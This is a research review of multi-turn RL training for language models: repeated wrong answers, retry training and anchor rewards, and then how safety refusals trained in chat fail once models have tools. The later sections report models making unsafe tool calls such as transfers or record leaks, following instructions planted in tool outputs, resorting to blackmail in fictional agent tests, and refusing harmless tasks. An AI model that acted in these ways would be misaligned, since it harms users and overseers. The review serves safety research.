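Training on single answers takes much less compute and engineering than agent training, because attempts are short and there is no environment to run. If what a model learned this way carried over to several turns, much of the agent training would be unnecessary. Mathematics problems offer a simple test of this. The model answers, a program reports only that the answer is wrong, and the model tries again.

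### The same wrong answer five times

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with PPO on single answers to competition mathematics problems. They then gave it up to five turns per problem. In nearly 70% of the cases where the model failed all five times, it gave the same wrong answer at every turn. On one puzzle about a repeating pattern of letter values, an untrained model kept changing its approach, although it never found the answer. After single-turn training, the model repeated one faulty derivation on all five turns.

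To find out whether training causes the repetition, they also tested published models before and after reinforcement learning. They measured the percentage of answers that the model had not already given to the same problem:

| Training | Model size | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32B | 78.0 | 65.7 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5B | 38.0 | 15.4 |
| GRPO | 0.5B | 34.0 | 24.3 |
| PPO | 7B | 57.6 | 51.7 |

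Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO without the divisions by answer length and standard deviation. Repetition increased in every row, so the increase isn't due to any single algorithm. We can't use the table to determine which algorithm is worst, because the models and their training data also differ between rows.

Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the repeated answers to low entropy. If a model draws each answer independently, the probability that two answers match is $\sum_y p(y)^2$, which is at least $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy. For five draws to be identical 70% of the time, one wrong answer would need a probability of about 0.93. But this argument assumes that the model ignores the conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers may copy them, and would then repeat its first answer even if that answer had started with a probability near 0.5.

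### Training with "try again"

Their remedy, Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO), puts the retries into training. After each wrong answer, the prompt for the next turn contains the problem, all earlier attempts and a message such as "Try again". The model trains with PPO on the whole exchange. In the version with exponential decay, a correct answer at turn $n$ earns $0.5^n$, so early success pays more. The trainer also subtracts a penalty for repetition:

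$$\lambda \left( 1 - \frac{E}{T} \right)$$

where $T$ is the number of turns and $E$ the number of different answers. Five identical wrong answers cost $0.8\lambda$, while five different wrong answers cost nothing. An outcome reward would treat these two failures alike.

The percentages of competition problems solved within five tries were:

| Model | Untrained | Single-turn PPO | UFO |
|---|---|---|---|
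| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.9 | 74.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.3 | 79.7 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.4 | 85.1 | 93.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 | 53.9 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.8 | 86.7 | 92.2 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained models comes from single-turn training, and UFO adds 5 to 11 points. UFO also raised the 3B Qwen model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 66.8 to 85.2. That gain is harder to interpret because MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeats an answer will always find the right one within five turns, even if it knows nothing. Random guessing with repeats would succeed 76% of the time.

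Both versions use PPO, so this experiment tests the training format, not the algorithm. The two versions also differ in how training treats failures, because of the repetition penalty. When Liu, Wang and colleagues compared reward schedules, exponential decay cut the number of turns by about 10% relative to a constant reward, with a similar success rate.

### A study that reached the opposite conclusion

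Three months later, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, trained the same 3B model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Their feedback said that the answer was wrong or badly formatted and asked the model to reflect and try again, for up to eight turns. They compared single-turn training with three multi-turn schemes:

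- **Constant reward, all answers.** Eventual success earns 1, and training updates every answer in the exchange.
- **Constant reward, last answer only.** The reward is the same, but training updates only the final answer.
- **Falling reward, all answers.** Success at turn $t$ earns $1/\log_2(t+1)$, which is 1, 0.63 and 0.5 for the first three turns.

Over eight turns, the model trained on single answers did about as well as the others. On separate single answers, the multi-turn models did worse, though less so with the falling reward.

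GRPO's formula suggests why. Suppose four attempts at a problem succeed at turns 1, 1, 2 and 3:

| Success at turn | Constant reward | Advantage | Falling reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.68 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.27 |

If the reward is the same whichever attempt succeeds, training does not favour getting the answer right the first time. A reward that falls with each attempt turns late successes into negative samples.

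Updating every answer worked better than updating only the last one. This surprised Liu, Song and colleagues, because updating every answer also reinforces the wrong answers that come before a success. It may have worked better because it penalises all eight wrong answers in a failed exchange, rather than only the last.

*REVES* (2026) also objects to giving a whole exchange the same credit, because some wrong answers are much closer to correct than others. Its method takes near misses from exchanges that ended in success and turns each into a single-turn training prompt that asks for a revision.

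#### What the two studies measured

Liu, Song and colleagues also object to how Liu, Wang and colleagues scored the single-turn model. In the main comparison, that model made five independent attempts, while the UFO model made five attempts in sequence and knew that the earlier ones were wrong. Knowing this helps any model that can use it, so the objection is fair, but it does not explain the whole effect. In a separate test, Liu, Wang and colleagues gave every model five turns with feedback, and multi-turn training still had a relative advantage of more than 6% at its peak.

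The second study also has a measurement problem. Liu, Song and colleagues compared eight turns with feedback against eight independent attempts, but they set the temperature to 0, so the model always chose its most probable token. The eight independent attempts are then nearly identical, and their score is little more than the accuracy of the first answer. The single-turn model scored about the same on both measures, so seven more turns with feedback added almost nothing, as we would expect from a model that keeps repeating itself. The multi-turn models started lower and caught up, so they gained more from retrying. On this reading, the two studies agree more than their titles suggest.

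#### Does complete information explain the disagreement?

Liu, Song and colleagues distinguish tasks by how much information the model has at the start. In a *complete-information* task, such as a mathematics problem, the first prompt contains everything needed, and the model learns little from a failed attempt except that one answer is wrong. They argue that such tasks don't need multi-turn training.

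This can't explain why the two studies disagree, because both used problems that were fully stated at the start. The difficulty of the problems is a better explanation. When Liu, Wang and colleagues tested their 3B models on GSM8K, the single-turn version scored 93.0 and UFO 95.3. The gap was 2.3 points, compared with 8.8 on the competition problems, so GSM8K leaves little room for retries to help. The reward also matters. UFO's reward falls with each turn, like the scheme that did the least damage on GSM8K, and its accuracy on single answers was about the same as with single-turn training. The algorithm may also have contributed, since one team used PPO and the other GRPO, but neither team tested both.

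More informative feedback can make retries much more useful. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 recent models feedback after each failure, ranging from a bare verdict to details of the failed tests. On one reasoning benchmark, five independent attempts solved at most about 14% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% in five attempts with written criticism. On a programming benchmark, the gap between the best and worst models was 10.8 points with independent attempts and 51.7 points with feedback. Some models resubmitted their failed attempts unchanged. The experiment compares finished models, so it can't show which training method produced the difference.

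### Requirements that arrive one at a time

Complete information matters more when users reveal what they want gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split ordinary instructions into pieces. One problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one per turn.

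"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Performance fell by 39% on average when the information arrived in pieces over several turns. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance when the same pieces were listed in a single prompt, so the wording explains little of the drop.

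The models became less consistent as well as less able. Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times. The score at the 90th percentile fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Models often guessed the missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it.

In a further test, earlier turns lowered GPT-4o's score even after it had all the information. It averaged 90.9 over four tasks when it received the requirements in one list and 59.1 when it received them gradually. When the user repeated every requirement in one last message, the average rose only to 76.6. The main difference from the list was the conversation before that message, including the model's own premature answers.

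The models in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and Laban and Hayashi did not train any of them. The results show that strong single-turn performance does not guarantee strong multi-turn performance, but they do not isolate the effect of the algorithm, negative samples or training format.

### Single-turn answers as anchors

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a model's better single-turn behaviour to improve its multi-turn behaviour. They study conversations in which the user adds information gradually and others in which the user corrects wrong details. In one conversation, the user asks for the total cost of 24 hours of physical therapy. Before the user gives the hourly price, the model invents an insurance policy that covers 80% of the bill. When the user then gives the price as $125 an hour, the model still applies the policy and answers $600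 instead of $3,000.

Using GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues traced 70% to 90% of the errors in such conversations to earlier replies. This share is probably higher than in ordinary use, because they examined only problems that the model usually solved when given all the information at once. The model's last answer resembled the one before it about equally often in successful and failed conversations, so the model does not seem to check whether its earlier reasoning is worth keeping.

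Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Single-Turn Anchors (RLSTA), works as follows:

1. Collect conversations in which the model does worse than it would with all the information in one prompt.
2. Sample eight final replies to each conversation.
3. Give each reply 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.
4. Add a bonus of one eighth of the *anchor reward* $R_s$, and train with GRPO on the totals.

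For a final reply $m$ with $|m|$ tokens, the anchor reward is

$$R_s = \left( \prod_{t=1}^{|m|} \pi_{\text{ref}}(m_t \mid i^{\text{full}}, m_{<t}) \right)^{1/|m|}$$

Here $i^{\text{full}}$ is a single prompt with all the correct information, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The reward is high if the original model would likely have written the same reply without the misleading conversation. In the therapy example, a reply that mentions insurance would get a low reward because nothing in the full prompt suggests it.

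Chen and colleagues compared RLSTA with three other methods, training on about 500 conversations. The scores are averages over two mathematics tests and one programming test:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 54.0 | 65.2 | 39.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.7 | 58.1 | 69.3 | 42.1 |
| DPO | 43.9 | 48.9 | 66.7 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 52.0 | 65.9 | 73.1 | 47.3 |
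| RLSTA | 57.2 | 67.6 | 78.4 | 49.8 |

RLSTA adds the anchor reward to GRPO, which improves results by 2 to 5 points. Ordinary GRPO on multi-turn conversations contributes more with all four models, adding 7 to 12 points. Single-turn accuracy in mathematics hardly changed after RLSTA. The anchor reward worked about as well without the correctness reward, so it could be useful for tasks that no program can grade.

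The comparison between supervised fine-tuning and DPO comes closer than the other experiments here to isolating the effect of negative samples. Both methods train on a correct single-turn reply placed at the end of the failed conversation, and DPO also trains against the model's original wrong reply. DPO did worse with three of the four models. On the conversations with corrections, it lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 58.5% to 36.8%. Likelihood displacement could be the reason, since right and wrong solutions to the same arithmetic problem share much of their text, but Chen and colleagues did not measure it. The two methods also used different learning rates and numbers of passes over the data.

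GRPO's lead over DPO cannot be attributed to the algorithm alone either, because GRPO trained on newly generated replies and DPO on a fixed set. The conversations have several turns, but RLSTA and GRPO train only the last reply, so each advantage applies to a single answer and blame does not have to be divided between turns.

### What training over many turns improves

A model that can recover from its mistakes benefits from having more turns, which ordinary success rates don't show. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced a measure that varies the number of turns as well as the number of attempts. Pass@(K,T) is the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds when each may use at most $T$ turns. If $c$ of $n$ sampled attempts succeed within $T$ turns, the estimate is

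$$\text{Pass@}(K,T) = 1 - \binom{n-c}{K} \Big/ \binom{n}{K}$$

For example, if two of 16 attempts succeed, the estimate for $K = 8$ is 77%.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions from HotpotQA, once with GRPO and once by imitating expert trajectories. Out of 100 test problems of each kind, the number solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of interaction each, was:

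| Problems | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the last kind of problem, the GRPO model solved nine that the imitating model never solved, and missed only one that the imitating model did solve. Its lead over the untrained model is less certain, since it gained five problems and lost one. The mathematics row is weak evidence about single-turn training, because neither model trained on mathematics. The results also don't isolate the effect of penalties, because the GRPO model learned from its own attempts while the imitating model copied an expert's.

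#### More recovery, not better single actions

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, used the same measure to compare GRPO, GiGPO and PPO. Two of their tasks allow a closer look at individual actions. Frozen Lake is the walk across the ice from earlier experiments, but here the agent never slips. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a complete program at every turn, sees the test results and revises it. The percentages of tasks that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in eight attempts were:

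| Training | Frozen Lake, quarter of turns | Frozen Lake, all turns | DeepCoder-MT, quarter of turns | DeepCoder-MT, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 58.5 | 42.8 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 31.9 | 78.0 | 31.5 | 66.5 |
| GiGPO | 34.6 | 71.5 | 28.7 | 58.7 |
| PPO | 40.4 | 85.0 | 34.5 | 64.8 |

With all the turns available (70 on Frozen Lake and 10 on DeepCoder-MT), all three methods beat the untrained model. With a quarter of the turns, they scored 8 to 14 points below the untrained model on DeepCoder-MT. The programming tasks can still be solved with fewer turns, because a correct program could pass on the first submission.

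This experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the algorithm, since all three methods started from the same model and made 16 attempts per task. PPO kept an advantage on Frozen Lake when turns were short, but not on DeepCoder-MT. Zhu and colleagues suggest that PPO's critic and GiGPO's comparisons of actions accurately identify which actions caused a failure only in simple environments. They did not train a version that ignored failures, so the effect of penalising them remains unknown.

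They put the untrained model and the GRPO-trained Qwen3-4B in the same states and sampled 16 next actions from each model. They scored these actions by their exact value on Frozen Lake and by how many tests the next program passed on DeepCoder-MT. The trained model did better in only 42.8% of states on Frozen Lake and 46.8% on DeepCoder-MT, but after a deliberately inserted error it did better in 65.7% and 67.3%. It also finished more of the attempts with inserted errors, 51.3% against the untrained model's 38.6% on Frozen Lake and 38.5% against 22.9% on DeepCoder-MT.

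The inserted errors were random wrong moves and programs that a smaller model had made worse, so they may be easier to notice than an agent's own mistakes. In a third test, with more natural errors, the models continued 191 attempts at BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, from just after a faulty tool call. The trained model corrected the call in 41.4% of the attempts and the untrained model in 27.2%.

The weaker first submissions on DeepCoder-MT resemble the result on GSM8K, where multi-turn training with a constant reward made single answers worse. On DeepCoder-MT too, a program that passes at the tenth turn earns the same reward as one that passes at the first. During training, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33, while the average quality of single submissions fell by 0.10.

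Zhu and colleagues therefore vary the turn limit during training. Their method, BudgetMix, draws a limit between 10% and 100% of the maximum for each group of attempts and tells the model how many turns remain. An attempt that needs eight turns earns 1 under a limit of ten and 0 under a limit of five. Slow successes sometimes count as failures, which has much the same effect as a falling reward. With GRPO, BudgetMix raised Qwen3-8B's DeepCoder-MT score from 31.5 to 45.5 when the model had a quarter of the turns. With all the turns, the score was almost unchanged at 66.8. The algorithm and the other settings stayed the same, so the gain comes from the training format.

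## Models trained to refuse in chat and then given tools

Developers have mostly trained models to refuse harmful requests in chat, where each reply is a single output. Mathematics models trained on single answers repeated the same mistake when they had to revise, so refusals might also fail to carry over to tool use. That failure would be more serious, because an agent with tools can transfer money or expose private records.

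### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They posed each harmful request to five models as ordinary chat, and again with tools such as one that starts a wire transfer or retrieves a patient's record. A language model judged whether each chat reply was a refusal. For tool use, a program checked every call against 20 rules, such as whether a required approval was missing. The percentages were:

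| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all harmful requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 54 | 52 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 35 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 29 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63 | 17 | 13 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 11 | 10 |

The last column shows the gap between chat and tool use. False alarms explain little of the gap, since the rules flagged at most 3.4% of runs on harmless requests.

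A refusal in chat was a poor guide to what the model did with tools. Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls for 52% of the requests it had refused in chat. The figure for requests it had not refused, inferred from the table, is about 62%. Command R had the smallest gap, mainly because it rarely used tools. It made a call for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

Adding safety reminders to the system prompt narrowed the gap in every model, from 25% to 3% in Gemma but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen. *Mind the GAP* (2026) had found that six leading models attempted forbidden tool calls even with such reminders.

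The prompts with tools also named specific tools, while the chat prompts did not. Gupta and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes from the tools and how much from the wording.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated these influences. They kept each harmful request the same and changed only the instructions and tools around it. The requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful agent tasks with similar harmless ones. The refusal rates, in percent, were:

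| Setting | Average of eight models | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 92 | 94 | 94 |
| Agent instructions, no tools | 94 | 96 | 94 |
| Tools visible, model told to reply in text | 77 | 55 | 87 |
| Tools visible, model told to call them | 53 | 10 | 78 |

Describing the model as an agent made little difference to refusals. Making the tools visible lowered refusals in all eight models, even though the instructions still asked for a text reply. The scoring could explain part of the drop, because a judge model scored the settings without tools, while a program looked for harmful calls in the settings with tools.

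### A weaker refusal signal explains only part of the gap

Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They subtracted the average hidden vector for harmless chat prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gives a direction associated with refusal. The further a prompt's hidden vector extends in this direction, the stronger its refusal signal.

The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, all except Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls. In pairs of prompts where only one led to an unsafe call, the signal was weaker for that prompt 76% to 86% of the time.

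They then restored the signal to its level in chat, which prevented 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen, 34% in Command R and 90% in Gemma, though Gemma's result rests on only about 40 unsafe calls. Unsafe calls remained in every model, so the weaker signal is unlikely to be their only cause. In most of the prevented cases the model made no call at all, and at least 80% of the calls that models still made were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. Parts of the model that this one measurement misses could also account for some of the remaining unsafe calls.

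Rodríguez and colleagues likewise found that models with tools still represented harmful requests internally as harmful. But that signal had to be much stronger than without tools before the models refused.

#### The format of tool descriptions

*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) traced part of the effect to how agents receive their tools. Developers usually describe each tool in JSON, a format of nested brackets and labelled fields. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat but only 3% when given a full set of agent instructions and tool descriptions.

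To find out which part of the input was responsible, Pan and colleagues added the parts one at a time. They measured how well the refusal signal from chat separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| With agent role and instructions | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
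| With tool descriptions in JSON as well | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| The same descriptions in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| JSON descriptions with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The tool descriptions caused the largest drop, and rewriting them in plain text recovered most of it. Replacing their words with nonsense helped little, so the format mattered more than the content. Length was not the main cause, since a chat prompt of similar length still scored between 0.867 and 0.916.

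These scores describe the model's internal state, not its behaviour. Behaviour also changed when Pan and colleagues counteracted the effect of the JSON format inside Llama, with refusals rising from 5% to 47.5%. A stronger correction mostly produced unusable output.

SafeKeep is a safeguard that has the model first judge each request with the tools described in plain text. Only requests that pass go on to the normal agent. Averaged over four models, refusals of harmful AgentHarm requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. With JSON descriptions in the judging step, they rose only to 45.0%, so the extra check and the plain text each account for about half of the gain. Going by the published accuracy figures, the share of harmless requests handled correctly fell from about 98% to 89%.

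### Tools that only inspect images

Tools can also weaken refusals when the harm is in the model's written answer rather than in a tool call. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models harmful questions about images, such as how to pickpocket the person in a photograph. The models could use tools to zoom in, label objects, read text or run code on the image.

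Without tools, the models failed to refuse 32.3% of the time on average, and giving them tools raised that rate by 5.7 points. The rate rose for every model on all three benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest rate without tools, rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. GPT-5.4 had the smallest increase, from 14.6% to 16.8%, and GLM-5V-Turbo had the largest, from 38.7% to 51.3%.

Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool results bury the original request under later text. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures became more common as it made more tool calls. This evidence is ambiguous because a model that is going to refuse has little reason to use a tool. In a more direct test, repeating the request and image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average.

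Two other tests rule out simpler explanations. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image produced almost the same failure rate as a real one (34.2% against 34.0%), so the zoomed image was not the problem. With minimal instructions, tools still raised failures in the five proprietary models by 3.8 points, against 4.2 with the standard instructions.

### Why training on replies might leave actions uncovered

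One possible explanation is that a typical DPO pair for refusal training contains no tool calls. The preferred output is a refusal and the rejected output is a harmful chat reply, so training on the pair makes a harmful tool call less likely only if the effect generalises from chat to tool use.

Training on whole attempts has a related weakness if the judge reads only the final reply. Suppose an agent sends a patient's record to a stranger and then writes that it can't share medical information. The reply looks safe, so the attempt earns a high reward. If other attempts in the group score lower, GRPO gives every token of this attempt a positive advantage, including those in the harmful call. The reverse happens with search agents, where GRPO penalises a good search because the final answer is wrong.

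Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, argue that most current safety training has this gap. But the experiments with and without tools can't confirm that the gap caused the failures, because they tested finished models and did not vary the training. Another possible cause, which Pan and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that training in tool use teaches models to associate JSON descriptions with taking action.

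The closest evidence from training is in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, which reports that most of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of chat without tools. In fictional tests where Claude 4 acted as an agent, it sometimes resorted to blackmail. Anthropic later trained a model on its usual harmful requests but added tool descriptions and varied system prompts to some of them. The model never needed the tools, yet its behaviour in such tests improved by a small but significant amount. The experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it can't separate their effects.

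Another Anthropic result shows that chat training can carry over to agent tasks. Anthropic trained Claude on conversations, without tools, in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. This reduced misbehaviour in the agent tests about as much as training on a much larger dataset of scenarios similar to the tests. The content of the training examples may therefore matter as much as whether they include tools. These tests measured blackmail and sabotage, though, and refusal may generalise differently.

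### MOSAIC: making refusal one of the agent's actions

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, train agents on whole attempts, including the tool calls. Their method, MOSAIC, has the agent follow a loop:

1. **Plan** the next step in writing.
2. **Check** the plan for risks, such as harmful intent or an action that can't be undone. The agent may skip this step.
3. **Act or refuse.** The agent calls a tool, gives a final answer or calls a special refusal tool, which ends the attempt.

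Training uses GRPO with four attempts at each task. A judge model reads the complete attempts and compares all six pairs. An attempt earns 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, so its score is between 0 and 3. The reward also includes up to 2 points for correct formatting and a deduction for long turns.

Comparing attempts gives GRPO a training signal even when all four would get the same "appropriate" or "inappropriate" label. But the scores are only relative. If all four attempts carry out a harmful request and the judge rates one slightly less bad than the other three, which tie, the scores are 3, 1, 1 and 1. Ignoring the other parts of the reward, the least bad attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, and GRPO makes it more likely.

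The judge can also reward needless refusals. In one example from training, a user asks for a summary of research on sound therapy, which is harmless:

| Attempt | Score | Advantage from this score |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a research file and summarises it | 2.5 | +1.26 |
| Refuses | 2.0 | +0.63 |
| Answers from general knowledge | 1.0 | −0.63 |
| Lists frequencies without a source | 0.5 | −1.26 |

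The refusal gets a positive advantage, even though the judge's instructions are to prefer helpful answers in borderline cases.

#### Results on four models

Agarwal and colleagues tested the trained agents on benchmarks that they had not used in training. The first two columns of results come from AgentHarm. The others come from Agent Security Bench, which includes tasks where an attacker has planted instructions in a tool's output. The percentages before and after training were:

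| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Planted instructions followed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 87 | 13 → 15 | 40 → 33 | 90 → 84 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86 → 89 | 13 → 23 | 46 → 43 | 44 → 85 |
| Phi-4 | 94 → 88 | 43 → 19 | 28 → 39 | 78 → 91 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 98 → 98 | 34 → 39 | 30 → 18 | 84 → 79 |

MOSAIC made Qwen2.5-7B safer, while its main benefit for Qwen3-4B was that the model completed far more harmless tasks. Phi-4 refused 43% of harmless tasks before training. Afterwards it was much more useful but less safe, and it followed planted instructions more often. The largest model already refused nearly all harmful tasks. Training made it better at ignoring planted instructions, but it refused slightly more harmless tasks.

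Each row comes from a single training run, and repeated runs varied widely. In six further runs with Qwen2.5-7B, refusals of harmful tasks ranged from 75% to 94% and refusals of harmless ones from 8% to 31%. The runs that refused the most and the fewest harmful tasks also refused the most and the fewest harmless ones, so some of the apparent gain in safety may be a general tendency to refuse. The model's drop in completed tasks is probably due to chance, because the six runs averaged 92% completion, slightly above the untrained model.

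The explicit check had a clearer effect than the pairwise comparisons. Without the check, Qwen2.5-7B refused 59% of harmful tasks, well below all six repeated runs. When the judge labelled each attempt separately instead of comparing pairs, the model refused 79%, which is within the range of those runs.

The loop can also change behaviour without training. GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks as ordinary agents, but refused more than 90% of them once they had the MOSAIC instructions and refusal tool. They also began to refuse 19% and 24% of harmless tasks, respectively.

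Yin and colleagues try to avoid over-refusal by scoring safety, usefulness and needless refusal separately. Their method, FATE, has the agent repair its own failed attempts and discards repairs that merely refuse a legitimate task. With Qwen3-8B, compliance with harmful requests fell from 71.9% to 12.5%, while refusals of harmless tasks fell from 10.4% to 8.2%. FATE's test tasks came from the same benchmarks as its training tasks, so its results may carry over less well to unfamiliar tasks than MOSAIC's.

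### No controlled comparison of DPO, PPO and GRPO

None of these studies compares DPO, PPO and GRPO with everything else held equal. Gupta, Takehi, Pan, Rodríguez and their colleagues tested existing models. Agarwal and colleagues changed the reward and the safety check but always trained with GRPO. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents became much safer after training, but it used only DPO.

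*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) includes both DPO and GRPO, but tests refusal only in single replies without tools. In *SafeEvolve*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) train agents with both methods in the same tool environment, but they trained the DPO agents on pairs produced by the original model, and the GRPO agents on new attempts with a reward calculated during training. A difference between the results could therefore come from the data or the reward instead of the algorithm.
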